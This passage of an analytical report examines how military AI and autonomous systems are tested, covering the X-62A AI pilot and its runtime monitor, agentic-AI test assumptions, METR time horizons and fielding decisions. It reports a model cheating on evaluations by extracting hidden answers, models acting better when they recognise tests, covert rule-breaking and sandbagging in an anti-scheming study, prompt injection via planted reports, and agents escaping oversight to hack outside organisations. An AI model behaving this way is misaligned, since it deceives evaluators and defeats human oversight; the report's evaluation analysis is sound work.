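The AI consistently beat human pilots in simulations that had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. The team added such rules before the live flights, so the simulated victories may overstate what the AI can do in a real aircraft.

The flights also left out much of what makes combat difficult. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) notes that in some sorties the X-62A flew against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons, and that most air combat now takes place beyond visual range. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that the aircraft had not been integrated with real-world sensors or tested in contested environments or against uncooperative adversaries.

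The Air Force has since begun to add the missing sensor data. In a later campaign, an AI agent on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. This is better evidence that the agent can work with imperfect information, though intercepting one aircraft on a test range is still much easier than intercepting an enemy formation.

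### An automatic monitor on the same aircraft

In September 2024 the X-62A flew with an automatic monitor, which supervised a human pilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 tests over five flights. The monitor repeatedly predicted whether a level 180-degree turn would still keep the aircraft within its limits. As the predicted margin shrank, the monitor blended more of that turn into the pilot's commands. It gave the turn a weight of

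λ = e^(−βh)

where h is the remaining margin and β determines how sharply the weight falls as the margin grows. At the limit λ is 1 and the monitor has full control, while far inside the limit λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies almost normally.

The pilot tried to break through altitude limits and a boundary on the map, and the monitor prevented it every time. However, the force on the aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The monitor had limited the command correctly, but the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the simplified model predicted. A monitor can also work properly and still fail to prevent a danger that nobody included in its design. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly because the monitor did not control speed, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

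Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety software, so an independent repeat would be useful. Testing the monitor with an AI in control would also be useful, since an AI may push against the limits in ways that a human pilot wouldn't. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related monitor that kept a neural network within its limits on a model of the X-62A, but only in simulation and after some tuning.

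### The VENOM flights of 2026

The X-62A is a single research aircraft, whereas the VENOM programme fits standard F-16s with a kit that lets AI control the aircraft and its sensors without changing its core software. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) reports that the modified jets began airworthiness flights in June 2026 and that an AI agent first controlled one in July. Months of ground tests and simulation since 2024 had preceded the flights.

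A pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent and can switch between human and AI control. As on the X-62A, the switch lets engineers try new agents without first proving each one reliable, but the pilot also has to make sure the flight meets its test objectives. Neither DVIDS nor DARPA (2026) reports how many flights were AI-controlled or how often pilots took back control, so the announcements are evidence that the kit works, but not yet that the agents are reliable.

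The next phase is meant to test several AI agents together and prepare them for combat beyond visual range. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme at DARPA, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and whether people could trust it in war. A monitor could keep several aircraft apart, but a limit that prevents an agent from misidentifying a distant aircraft would be much harder to write.

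### Why decision aids are harder to limit

Engineers can usually express physical limits as distances, speeds or heights. For example, Hobbs and colleagues write the rule that a wingman must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft at the same altitude as

√[(x_L − x_W)² + (y_L − y_W)²] − 30 ≥ 0

where the letters L and W mark the positions of the lead aircraft and the wingman. A computer can check this many times a second, and two people with the same position data would agree about whether the wingman had broken the rule.

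Suppose a planning aid recommends a route for a supply convoy. A monitor can reject a route over a bridge that is too weak for the trucks. But a route that leads into an ambush may have ordinary slopes, distances and bridges. To recognise the danger, the monitor would need to know at least as much about the enemy as the planning aid does, and it would then be about as hard to test.

Simple rules can still catch some bad advice. A rule could have rejected the infrared weapon that an Air Force planning aid chose for a target under cloud, if someone had anticipated that combination. Rules also work for some AI agents that act through software, since a monitor can block a forbidden command even if it can't evaluate the agent's reasoning.

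Choosing a fallback is also difficult. A truck can often park safely, but if a decision aid withholds its advice, a doctor or an officer may have to decide with less information. Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, a prototype that helps hospital staff assess emergency patients. It applies clinicians' rules to a patient's vital signs, symptoms and other details, and suggests diagnoses, tests and treatments. The clinician can inspect its reasoning and makes the final judgement, but a wrong diagnosis may still follow correctly from the rules.

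For such systems, limiting what people can do with the advice may be more practical than automatically judging every recommendation. For example, a commander could let officers use the planning aid to choose among roads that scouts have recently checked, but require new reconnaissance before a convoy takes any other road.

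## Testing systems built on general-purpose AI models

A planning aid that compares three roads gives an officer one answer to accept or reject. An AI agent combines a general-purpose AI model with tools and memory so that it can pursue a goal over many steps, and it can take dozens of actions before anyone sees a result. Suppose the unit in the truck example also gets a supply agent, and an officer tells it to keep three forward companies supplied for a week. The agent decides which reports to read, looks up fuel stocks, passes route planning to a second agent and loading to a third, books the trucks, and leaves notes for the next shift.

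A tester who checks only the final plan could miss serious faults. The plan may look fine even if the agent cancelled another unit's booking to make it work, or guessed a fuel figure that happened to be right. Testers therefore have to judge every step the agent took as well as the plan.

Small error rates also matter more over a long chain of steps. If the agent gets each of 40 independent steps right 99% of the time, it completes all 40 without a mistake only 67% of the time. It may notice and repair some mistakes, but it may also build on them, and a wrong stock figure at step 3 can make every later step wrong.

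Good results for the underlying model don't show that the deployed system will work either. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, the agent built on it, and the deployed system, which includes other agents, the operators and their organisation. A model with excellent benchmark scores may still misuse the booking tool, and an agent that works well with an alert tester may do badly in a headquarters where nobody reads its notes.

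### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

Richard and colleagues, most of whom worked on the paper for the research group Arcadia Impact, screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO. They extracted 240 testing practices and asked what each one takes for granted about the system under test. They arrived at eight assumptions in four groups, and argue that agents weaken all of them:

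| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | Two similar-looking actions can have very different consequences |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs when they design the test | The agent chooses what to read as it runs |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and systems is fixed before deployment | Tools and other agents can join later |
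| Stability | Repeated trials are independent results from one stable process | Early differences carry through later steps, and memory links one run to the next |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory can change behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed during a task | The agent can reorder its priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents that work alone can conflict when they exchange work |
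| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to stop it | Opacity, delegation and speed leave the person less able to step in |

One of their scenarios shows most clearly the trouble with sorting behaviour into classes. An agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between two support areas, and also to move the unit that is screening the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester who sampled one case from that class might check the harmless one and never see the other.

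When an agent chooses its own inputs, the tester also loses some control over the experiment. Suppose she runs the supply agent in good and bad weather to see how weather affects its plans. In bad weather the agent may consult different reports, so she can't easily tell whether the weather or the change of sources made the plan worse. An enemy can exploit the same freedom by planting an instruction in a report, such as to send all fuel to one depot, which the agent takes as an order. Computer scientists call this prompt injection. The usual checks on incoming data would miss it if the report had the correct format and plausible numbers.

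Memory causes a problem that is harder to notice. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains a picture of the sea around a naval task group. When the watch changes, the new officer inherits both the sensors' observations and the agent's inferences from earlier ones, and can't tell them apart. The agent now behaves differently from the one that testers examined, but because nobody has changed the software, nothing prompts a new test.

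A change of priorities is even harder to judge. An agent may move fuel from one company to another because new intelligence justifies it, or because it has misunderstood what the commander wants. The order is the same in both cases, so the tester can tell them apart only by examining how the agent reached its decision. According to Richard and colleagues, nobody yet has a standard criterion for when a sensible adjustment becomes drift.

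The composability problem can arise even when no single part makes a mistake. The supply unit's routing agent might choose a road with a bridge that is strong enough for a normal load, while the loading agent puts two days' supplies on each truck to save fuel. The truck is then too heavy for the bridge.

### How far the argument goes

These findings come from reasoning about what agents do and what test methods require. Richard and colleagues ran no tests of their own, and most of the documents they reviewed predate military use of agents. They also interviewed about a dozen people, but found them through personal contacts. They acknowledge that classified programmes, or the informal skill of experienced testers, may already deal with some of the problems.

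Some experiments outside the military support the argument. Richard and colleagues cite studies in which repeated runs of the same model gave substantially different results, and others in which agents drifted from their goals or broke constraints under pressure. It is reasonable to expect similar problems in a military headquarters, but these studies can't show how common they would be there.

Testers could measure much of this for a particular agent. They might give the same 50 planning problems to the supply agent with an empty memory and to a copy with a month of accumulated notes. If the two perform about equally well, a month of notes probably doesn't make the test evidence much less reliable.

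Giving an agent a fixed list of tools, no permanent memory and no authority to delegate would also make several of the eight assumptions true again. It would make the agent less useful, though, since commanders want one that remembers the campaign. The more memory and delegation the buyer chooses to allow, the more testing the agent will need, so it seems wise to start with little of either.

### Claims that remain testable

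Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support broad claims about how an entire agent system behaves. They think testers could support four narrower kinds of claim, provided that the methods mature. For the supply agent, with invented thresholds, these might be:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| A bounded task | The agent plans resupply for three named companies, up to a week ahead, from six listed databases |
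| A correct path | In at least 99% of runs, it checks bridge limits and fuel stocks before it books a truck |
| An enforced limit | Separate software blocks any attempt to book another unit's trucks |
| Limited variation between runs | Given the same reports, at least 95% of its plans deliver every urgent load on time |

The enforced limit works like the truck's runtime monitor, though it cannot make a permitted booking sensible.

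To test the claim about variation, testers must run the same problem repeatedly. As with the truck's handover claim, they need 59 successes in a row on each problem, or 1,180 runs for 20 planning problems. Repeated runs are much easier with an agent than with a truck, because testers can run many copies at once. If each run takes half an hour, 100 copies would finish them all in about six hours.

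Scoring the runs takes longer. If a person needs ten minutes to read the record of each run, reading 1,180 records takes nearly 200 hours. Another AI model could do the first pass, but if it comes from the same developer as the agent, it may miss the same mistakes. Each run also has to start from a separate copy of the memory. If all the runs inherit one wrong note, testers learn little more from them than from repeated trials with one confused operator.

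Narrow claims can leave a gap. The supply agent could meet all four and still produce a plan that an experienced quartermaster would reject, perhaps because it sends every truck down the same road on the same morning, which no claim addresses. The assurance case has to explain why the narrow claims are enough for the intended use, and Richard and colleagues regard that argument, more than the claims or the test data, as the weak point.

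### Why they leave supervision aside

Richard and colleagues identify human supervision as one of the eight assumptions but do not assess how testers could support it. Because supervision depends on the operator and the system together, they say, the evidence has to come from experiments with people, which their collection of testing practices does not include. They also argue that stability has to come first, because an operator can learn when to rely on an agent only if it performs consistently enough for her to understand how it behaves.

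This is a fair limit for a paper to set, but it leaves out human review, the safeguard that officials mention most often. A system can have good evidence for every technical claim and still depend on an officer who has ten seconds to read an option and cannot see its sources. Testers would also need to measure how much she relies on the agent, using a version that stays the same throughout the experiment. If the agent changes every week, they may have to freeze it for that long and accept that the result describes only that version.

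### When the tests are too easy

The clearest measured case of testing falling behind general-purpose models comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers first pay professionals to do the tasks and average the times of those who succeed. They then run an AI agent on each task six times and fit a curve to its successes and failures. A simple curve of this kind is

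P = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵏ]

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. An officer who hears that an agent can do "16-hour tasks" could easily expect far too much of it. METR does not report 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks to estimate them accurately.

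To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, researchers need a test suite with enough tasks the agent fails. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR relied on estimates for the other 26. Only five tasks in the suite were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

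Five tasks can't support a precise result. If an agent solves four of them, its true success rate on tasks of that length could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. Running the same five again adds little, because an agent tends to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

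An evaluation should take about a day of computing, but METR needs at least one to two weeks because equipment fails and people have to review suspicious runs. It therefore skips some models. More staff would help METR evaluate more of them. METR also lacks a method for evaluating open-ended work, where experts may disagree about what counts as success, and more staff would help less with that problem.

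### From 11 hours to 270

In June 2026 a different problem, cheating, made the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost meaningless. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy to improve its score. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

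The model's estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider any of the values reliable. The low figure presumably counts these runs as failures, which may underestimate the model because it might have solved the tasks without cheating if it had tried. Counting them as successes, as the high figure presumably does, credits the model with work it did not do.

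For someone deciding whether to use the agent, the cheating may matter more than the horizon. If a headquarters judges the supply agent by how many requests it closes, an agent that closes them without sending trucks would get an excellent score. Testers should report such runs separately and say what the agent did, because an average that includes them hides the behaviour most likely to cause harm. METR believes the instructions given to a model affect how often it cheats, so a low rate in one test set-up may not carry over to another.

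OpenAI's own monitoring had caught the cheating, and METR thought that such obvious misbehaviour made it more likely that people would notice something worse. But the evaluation was not fully independent, because OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's published summary.

### Longer tasks and tasks without a pass mark

METR has since changed what it measures. Its September evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 focused on whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research (METR, 2026). METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

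In November, METR published results from an expanded set of tasks. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a report in The Information, says the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

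At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. A model that can do a week's work today could do ten weeks' work by next November. To measure that, METR would need to find professionals willing to spend ten weeks on a single task, or guess how long they would take. The longer tasks therefore let METR measure longer horizons, but still only up to a limit.

The update also includes work that is difficult to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are a reason for caution about the long time horizons, especially for a commander who wants judgement more than code.

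Testers can also avoid a ceiling by using a task that can always be done better, which they can keep using after agents get good at it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR asked agents to speed up the training of a small language model and compared the cost of their improvements with the cost of human work. Six models could each spend up to $10,000 a run. People became the cheaper way to get further improvement once the budget passed a threshold, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. The human cost figures are shaky because they rely on interviews with two volunteers and estimates by an AI model.

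It is also uncertain how well any of these scores predict performance in a headquarters. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks were unrealistic because a computer scored every answer, no task involved other agents, and few tasks limited resources or punished mistakes. METR had itself acknowledged these differences. They matter less for measuring whether software skills are improving than for judging command work, which involves other people, scarce trucks and mistakes that nobody can undo.

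Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI. He found that the length of real research tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. This is one commentator's reading of one company's data, and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve. Testers still have good reason to try an agent on the unit's own work before relying on a public score.

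### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. A learner driver may keep to the speed limit during her driving test and speed on the way home, so the examiner learns how well she can drive but not how she usually drives. A model could also behave differently under test, even if nobody designed it to deceive.

Suppose the supply agent books trucks without permission on 5% of the tasks it treats as real, but on only 0.1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the testers will observe unauthorised bookings in

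0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059

or about 0.6% of runs. The rate in service would be more than eight times higher. Running ten times as many tests would give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. If the testers made the tests realistic enough that the agent recognised only half of them, they would observe a rate of about 2.6%, which is much closer to the truth.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and the British AI safety organisation Apollo Research, measured whether this recognition affects behaviour. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better because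 of the training or because it recognised the tests.

To separate them, the researchers altered how aware the model was of being tested. Greater awareness reduced covert actions, and less awareness increased them. They concluded that the model's recognition of the tests might explain at least part of the improvement. The design is strong because it tests cause and effect, whereas most evidence on the subject shows only that models can tell tests from real use. But it depends on reasoning that people can read, and o3 is now an old model, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current agents.

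A clean test result can therefore mean either that a model behaves well or that it has learned to hide misbehaviour. The Decoder reported that METR, discussing GPT-5.6 Sol, warned that if later models misbehaved much less, "models may have learned to evade detection". But good behaviour is not proof of deception, and treating it as proof would make every result count against the model. Testers can look for evidence that distinguishes the two, for example by comparing runs that look like tests with runs built from ordinary work.

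Military exercises are particularly easy for an agent to recognise because units often mark exercise messages with the word "exercise" so that nobody mistakes them for real orders. Testers could also run the agent on copies of real message traffic, block any orders it issues, and compare its behaviour with the exercise results. A large difference would mean that the exercise was a poor guide to the agent's behaviour in real use, whatever the cause.

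### What the Pentagon has promised for Agent Network

The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026. Its AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders structured options within seconds, according to *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026). The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office leads the project with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Early uses include military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

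The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" and said people would keep authority over targeting decisions. Neither Edwards nor MeriTalk reports a pass mark, a schedule or a test result. Launch announcements seldom include such details, and much of the work is probably classified, so the project may have a better test plan than the public can see. But outsiders cannot yet judge whether the department has kept its promise.

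As described, the system raises most of the problems that Richard and colleagues identified. Agents that scan live systems will receive inputs that no tester selected. Established defence companies and newer firms will supply agents for a common network, so tests of each company's product won't show how the products work together. Units are meant to share the network instead of building their own tools, which should make testing more efficient, but a fault in a shared agent could affect several commands at once.

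The promise about human judgement also needs to be measurable. Testers could plant a false report, such as a sighting of a missile launcher that is really a decoy, and check whether the resulting option shows the commander the report's source. They could then count how often commanders reject options based on false reports and accept sound ones. Demonstrations also need to measure how long checking takes, because if an option takes five seconds to produce and ten minutes to check, the commander will either lose most of the promised speed or skip the check.

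### The Army's new command system

The Army plans to start fielding its Next Generation Command and Control system in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Its testers have been open about the difficulty of testing it. "Evaluating AI is tough," Christopher Nelson of the Army Test and Evaluation Command told a conference, as reported in AFCEA's *Army Seeks Solutions for Evaluating New Technologies*. He added that the command had never evaluated a true data layer, the software that lets different systems share information, because the Army had never had one.

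The problem Nelson described was more the lack of a method than a shortage of staff. He said that asking a language model how it reached an answer only validates the biases of the user and the model, and he invited companies to suggest something better. His admission is credible because he had a strong incentive to sound more confident.

The command has promised continuous evaluation, in which testers work beside soldiers and developers while the system is still changing. Nelson said that testers had joined more than ten hands-on events with two divisions and remained independent, reporting to the Army's vice chief of staff. This seems a sensible way to find faults early, but it is less suited to showing that the final system works. Each event may have involved different software, and few results would remain if testers had to discard the older ones.

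Nelson also argued that speed can make testing more rigorous if testers start early and share their data. That may be true for problems they already know how to measure, such as lost connections or slow displays, but they can't determine whether a model's recommendation was sound just by working faster.

The Army's evaluators had no results on the command network to share after the July exercise at Fort Irwin, and the Pentagon has since stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports. Outside researchers therefore can't check whether continuous evaluation has caught the kinds of faults that agents are likely to have, nor can they infer from the lack of public results that the tests went badly or never took place.

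Army Cyber Command says it trains AI agents for jobs such as network analysis, tests them in an isolated environment, and then lets them work on the Army's part of the military network while human operators check the results. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said the agents start with the limited permissions of a new human operator, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. He intends to loosen the restrictions gradually.

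The isolated environment has to contain the agents, because agents from leading AI companies have already escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations. Eubank said that so far none of his had strayed. That is more reassuring the more tasks they have done, but even 100 tasks without an incident would show only that the incident rate is below about 3% per task. The operators also retrain the agents between tasks, so earlier successes may be weaker evidence of how the current agents will behave.

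A separate Army project, Griffin, is meant to let agents respond to attacks. The Army's monitoring software already detects malicious activity about 90% of the time, according to Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser. The published account doesn't include a false-alarm rate. That rate matters more once an agent can act on its own. Suppose 100 of a million daily events are malicious, and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It would catch 90 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so an agent that blocked every flagged user would cut off about 11 legitimate users for each attacker. Eubank said the Army had not yet decided which responses agents would be allowed to make, and that it would start with its own part of the network.

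## Deciding whether to field, and keeping the decision current

The evidence about a system is rarely complete when an official has to decide whether to field it. For the example truck, she might have 400 clean missions with the current software, good results from the handover trial and almost no data on deep mud. She can wait for more evidence, field the truck throughout its operating envelope, field it in a narrower envelope, or lend a few trucks to one unit and watch them closely.

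### Comparing the choices

Suppose she believes there is a 70% chance that the truck meets its harm target, and she scores each outcome on an invented scale that combines deliveries, injuries and money. A truck that meets the target is worth 100 points if she fields it fully. One that misses the target costs 300, because it hurts people and the army then has to withdraw a fleet it has come to depend on. If she restricts the truck to a few familiar roads away from villages, a good truck is worth half as much, but a bad one does far less damage:

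| Choice | Truck meets its target (70%) | Truck misses its target (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field fully | +100 | −300 | −20 |
| Field with restrictions | +50 | −40 | +23 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full fielding has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20, so she would do better to keep the trucks in the depot than to release them without restrictions. Restricted fielding is the best of the three choices, and would remain so at any probability between about 44% and 84%.

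The scores are harder to defend than the probability. If she put the loss from a bad truck at 100 instead of 300, full fielding would be worth +40 and be the best choice. Much of the disagreement about how fast to field is over scores like these, which people rarely write down.

Urgency doesn't always change the best choice. Suppose waiting loses 50 points because soldiers keep dying in ordinary convoys. Full fielding is now better than waiting, but restricted fielding is still better than both, unless most of those deaths happen on the roads she has excluded.

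Restrictions also work only if units follow them. A commander who is short of drivers may send the truck through the villages anyway. If units ignored the restrictions entirely, the value of fielding would fall back to −20. On these figures, restricted fielding beats waiting only if units follow the restrictions at least about half the time.

### What another test would be worth

Before deciding, she could order a test that 90% of good trucks and 20% of bad ones would pass. The truck would pass 69% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). After a pass, the chance that it is good rises to 91%, which is enough for full fielding. After a failure the chance falls to 23%, and she should keep the truck back. The expected value with the test is therefore

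0.63 × 100 − 0.06 × 300 = 45

This is 22 points more than restricted fielding without the test, so she should give up at most 22 points to run the test, including any points lost to delay. If each week of delay loses one point, she should not hold the trucks back for a test that takes longer than 22 weeks.

A stricter test adds little. Suppose good trucks fail once in 10,000 missions and bad ones fail exactly as often as the limit allows. The 30-week test requires 2,995 missions without a failure, which 74% of the good trucks and 5% of the bad ones would achieve. It raises the expected value from 45 to about 47, but takes eight weeks longer, which loses eight points at a point a week. The sensible course is to field the truck with restrictions while running the long test.

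Lending a few trucks to one unit can test them while they deliver supplies. Suppose a good truck gains 10 points during the trial and a bad one loses 8, for an average gain of 4.6. If the trial separates good trucks from bad as well as the test does, the total is about 50, the best result so far. But if half the bad trucks would get through the trial without trouble, she should keep even a successful truck in the narrower envelope, and the total is only about 30. The trial is therefore worth much more if someone plans in advance what to measure.

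### The case for moving faster

The Pentagon's leaders consider delay very harmful. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence act, quotes the phrase "speed wins" from Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026. Hegseth had already argued for accepting more risk in buying weapons so as to reduce the risk in battle.

Some testers agree that they have been too slow. In *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* (2026), Major General Patrick Gaydon, who commands the Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC), and Christopher Barrett, technical director of its evaluation branch, write, "Testing costs too much and takes too long. Guilty." They complain that under the old sequence the final report often came too late to influence the design or the early decisions.

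In *After DOT&E*, Jones (2025) makes a similar case for a smaller central test office. He reports that developers describe long periods of uncertainty followed by demands for tests that were not in the original requirements. Some of those demands exposed important problems, while others caused a lot of rework without making clear what evidence would have been enough. Jones favours a 2025 Senate proposal that would have ended the office's power to approve test plans in advance for some software programmes, but given it open access to the data.

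Fielding a system can also provide information that range testing cannot. In 2024 the Army sent four prototype laser-armed vehicles to the Middle East. Officials said afterwards that results from laboratories and test ranges were "very different from the tactical environment", according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). If that is generally true, more time on the range would have produced more data that did not represent tactical conditions.

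### The former test directors' objections

Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin were the last two confirmed heads of the Pentagon's operational test office before the cuts of 2025. In *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), they warn of faults that appear only when systems work together, such as a drone that can't connect through one particular network under one condition. They also worry that a good demonstration or a contractor's report can make an unready weapon look ready.

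Schmidt and Guertin argue that less testing can slow adoption. Commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know, so a weapon that arrives early may sit unused. This is plausible, and the fighter pilot who switched off his AI assistant is one example, but they offer no measurements of how often it happens.

The Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun was a famous failure of this kind. The Army rushed it into production in the 1980s after inadequate developmental tests. Jones repeats the story that the gun mistook a latrine's exhaust fans for enemy aircraft. The Pentagon cancelled it shortly after the newly created test office judged it ineffective. Jones wants the office to be smaller, but treats the case as proof that somebody has to judge whether a weapon works before money and politics make it impossible to stop.

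He also cites the best evidence against his own position, in a footnote. GAO reviewed dozens of programmes in 2015 and found that fewer than 10% had significant disagreements with the test office since 2010. Most disputes added only modest delays and costs, and in the few that added more, GAO thought the office's concerns were valid. The study predates monthly software releases, so it may understate the friction today. But anyone who claims that independent oversight causes long delays should have newer figures that show it.

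The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Schmidt and Guertin want units to try incremental updates in service, if the trials are controlled and reversible. Their longer paper, *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026), proposes counting sound developmental results towards the operational evaluation, which would avoid repeating trials. Gaydon and Barrett want much the same.

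Who judges the results remains in dispute. ATEC's testers work for the Army, which wants the weapon, while the Pentagon's test office is outside the Army. The cuts removed that office's senior civilian deputies, who had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes, according to GAO findings quoted by Senator Warren's office (2026). A lower-ranking action officer may spot the same fault but have more trouble persuading a general to delay because of it.

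Both sides have an interest in the answer. Gaydon is defending a reform he leads, and Schmidt and Guertin are defending an office they ran.

### SGT STOUT

The Army presents its SGT STOUT air-defence vehicle as a success for early fielding. The vehicle is an armoured Stryker with a radar, Stinger missiles and a 30-millimetre cannon, and it protects moving troops from drones, helicopters and aeroplanes. Because soldiers operate it, it tests the argument about fielding speed but provides little evidence about adaptive software.

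Army leaders ordered the M-SHORAD system in February 2018 as an urgent need. A battalion in Germany received the first four vehicles in April 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army’s Maneuver Short-Range Air Defense (M-SHORAD) System* (2026). Gaydon and Barrett date the early deliveries to 2022, which is still faster than the seven to 15 years they say the process would once have taken.

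The evidence at that point was thin. DOT&E's *Maneuver-Short Range Air Defense (M-SHORAD) Increment 1* describes a late-2020 assessment that measured the vehicle against the Army's urgent order but was not meant to determine whether it would be effective in combat. The testers departed from the approved plan, partly because COVID restrictions left them without a helicopter to use as a target. Nobody had tested the vehicle under electronic attack. The live-fire tests of its protection and weapons were adequate, but DOT&E concluded that the Army still had to overcome several challenges before it could show that the vehicle was effective, reliable enough for units to use, and able to survive. The details are classified.

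The vehicle originally carried one launcher for Stingers and another for larger Hellfire missiles. According to GAO's *Army Modernization*, the Army decided to replace the Hellfire launcher in September 2021, after the first platoon had its vehicles, because an operational assessment had raised concerns about performance and safety. The Army did not plan to start refitting the vehicles it had already bought until fiscal 2026, at least four years after that decision.

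Supporters of fielding quickly can fairly say that, despite the fault, the Army still provided some air defence in Europe years sooner. The vehicles still had a cannon and Stingers. Testing also continued after the first deliveries, and in 2024 ATEC's teams collected data during exercises the units had already planned, which cost less than a separate test.

But an assessment revealed the launcher problem, so it is hardly an example of learning from use instead of testing. The Army would have avoided at least some of the refitting if it had resolved the concerns before buying more vehicles. Outsiders can count the years saved, but they can't measure the benefit because nobody has published evidence of what the early vehicles achieved.

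The Army also put the first vehicles into service before it approved a full requirements document in November 2022. It planned its decision on full-rate production for fiscal 2026. By April 2026 it had equipped three battalions and two-thirds of a fourth, at 36 vehicles each, or about 132 of the 144 vehicles in the original plan. The decision can still affect later orders, including those for two National Guard battalions, but it comes too late to affect whether most of the first 144 are built.

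On balance, the case supports fielding a first platoon early under close observation, but it gives much less support to equipping several battalions before the main decision. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no separate chapter on the SGT STOUT, so the public has little independent evidence about whether the Army has overcome the challenges DOT&E listed in 2021.

The next version is late, but testing does not seem to be the cause. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports GAO's finding that none of that version's critical technologies is fully mature.

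### Four lasers and 10,000 headsets

The laser vehicles sent to the Middle East were another version of the SGT STOUT. Soldiers' first reactions were lukewarm, and all four vehicles were back in the United States by November 2024. Based on less than a year of use of these prototypes, the Army decided not to field the design, which would have meant a much larger purchase.

Even this small deployment prevented the technical tests planned for that year, and DOT&E reported that adequate testing could not begin until the vehicles came home or more became available. The Army therefore learned that soldiers were unimpressed with the laser, but gathered fewer of the measurements that would help engineers design a better one. Prototypes sent to a unit should be accompanied by instruments to collect such measurements.

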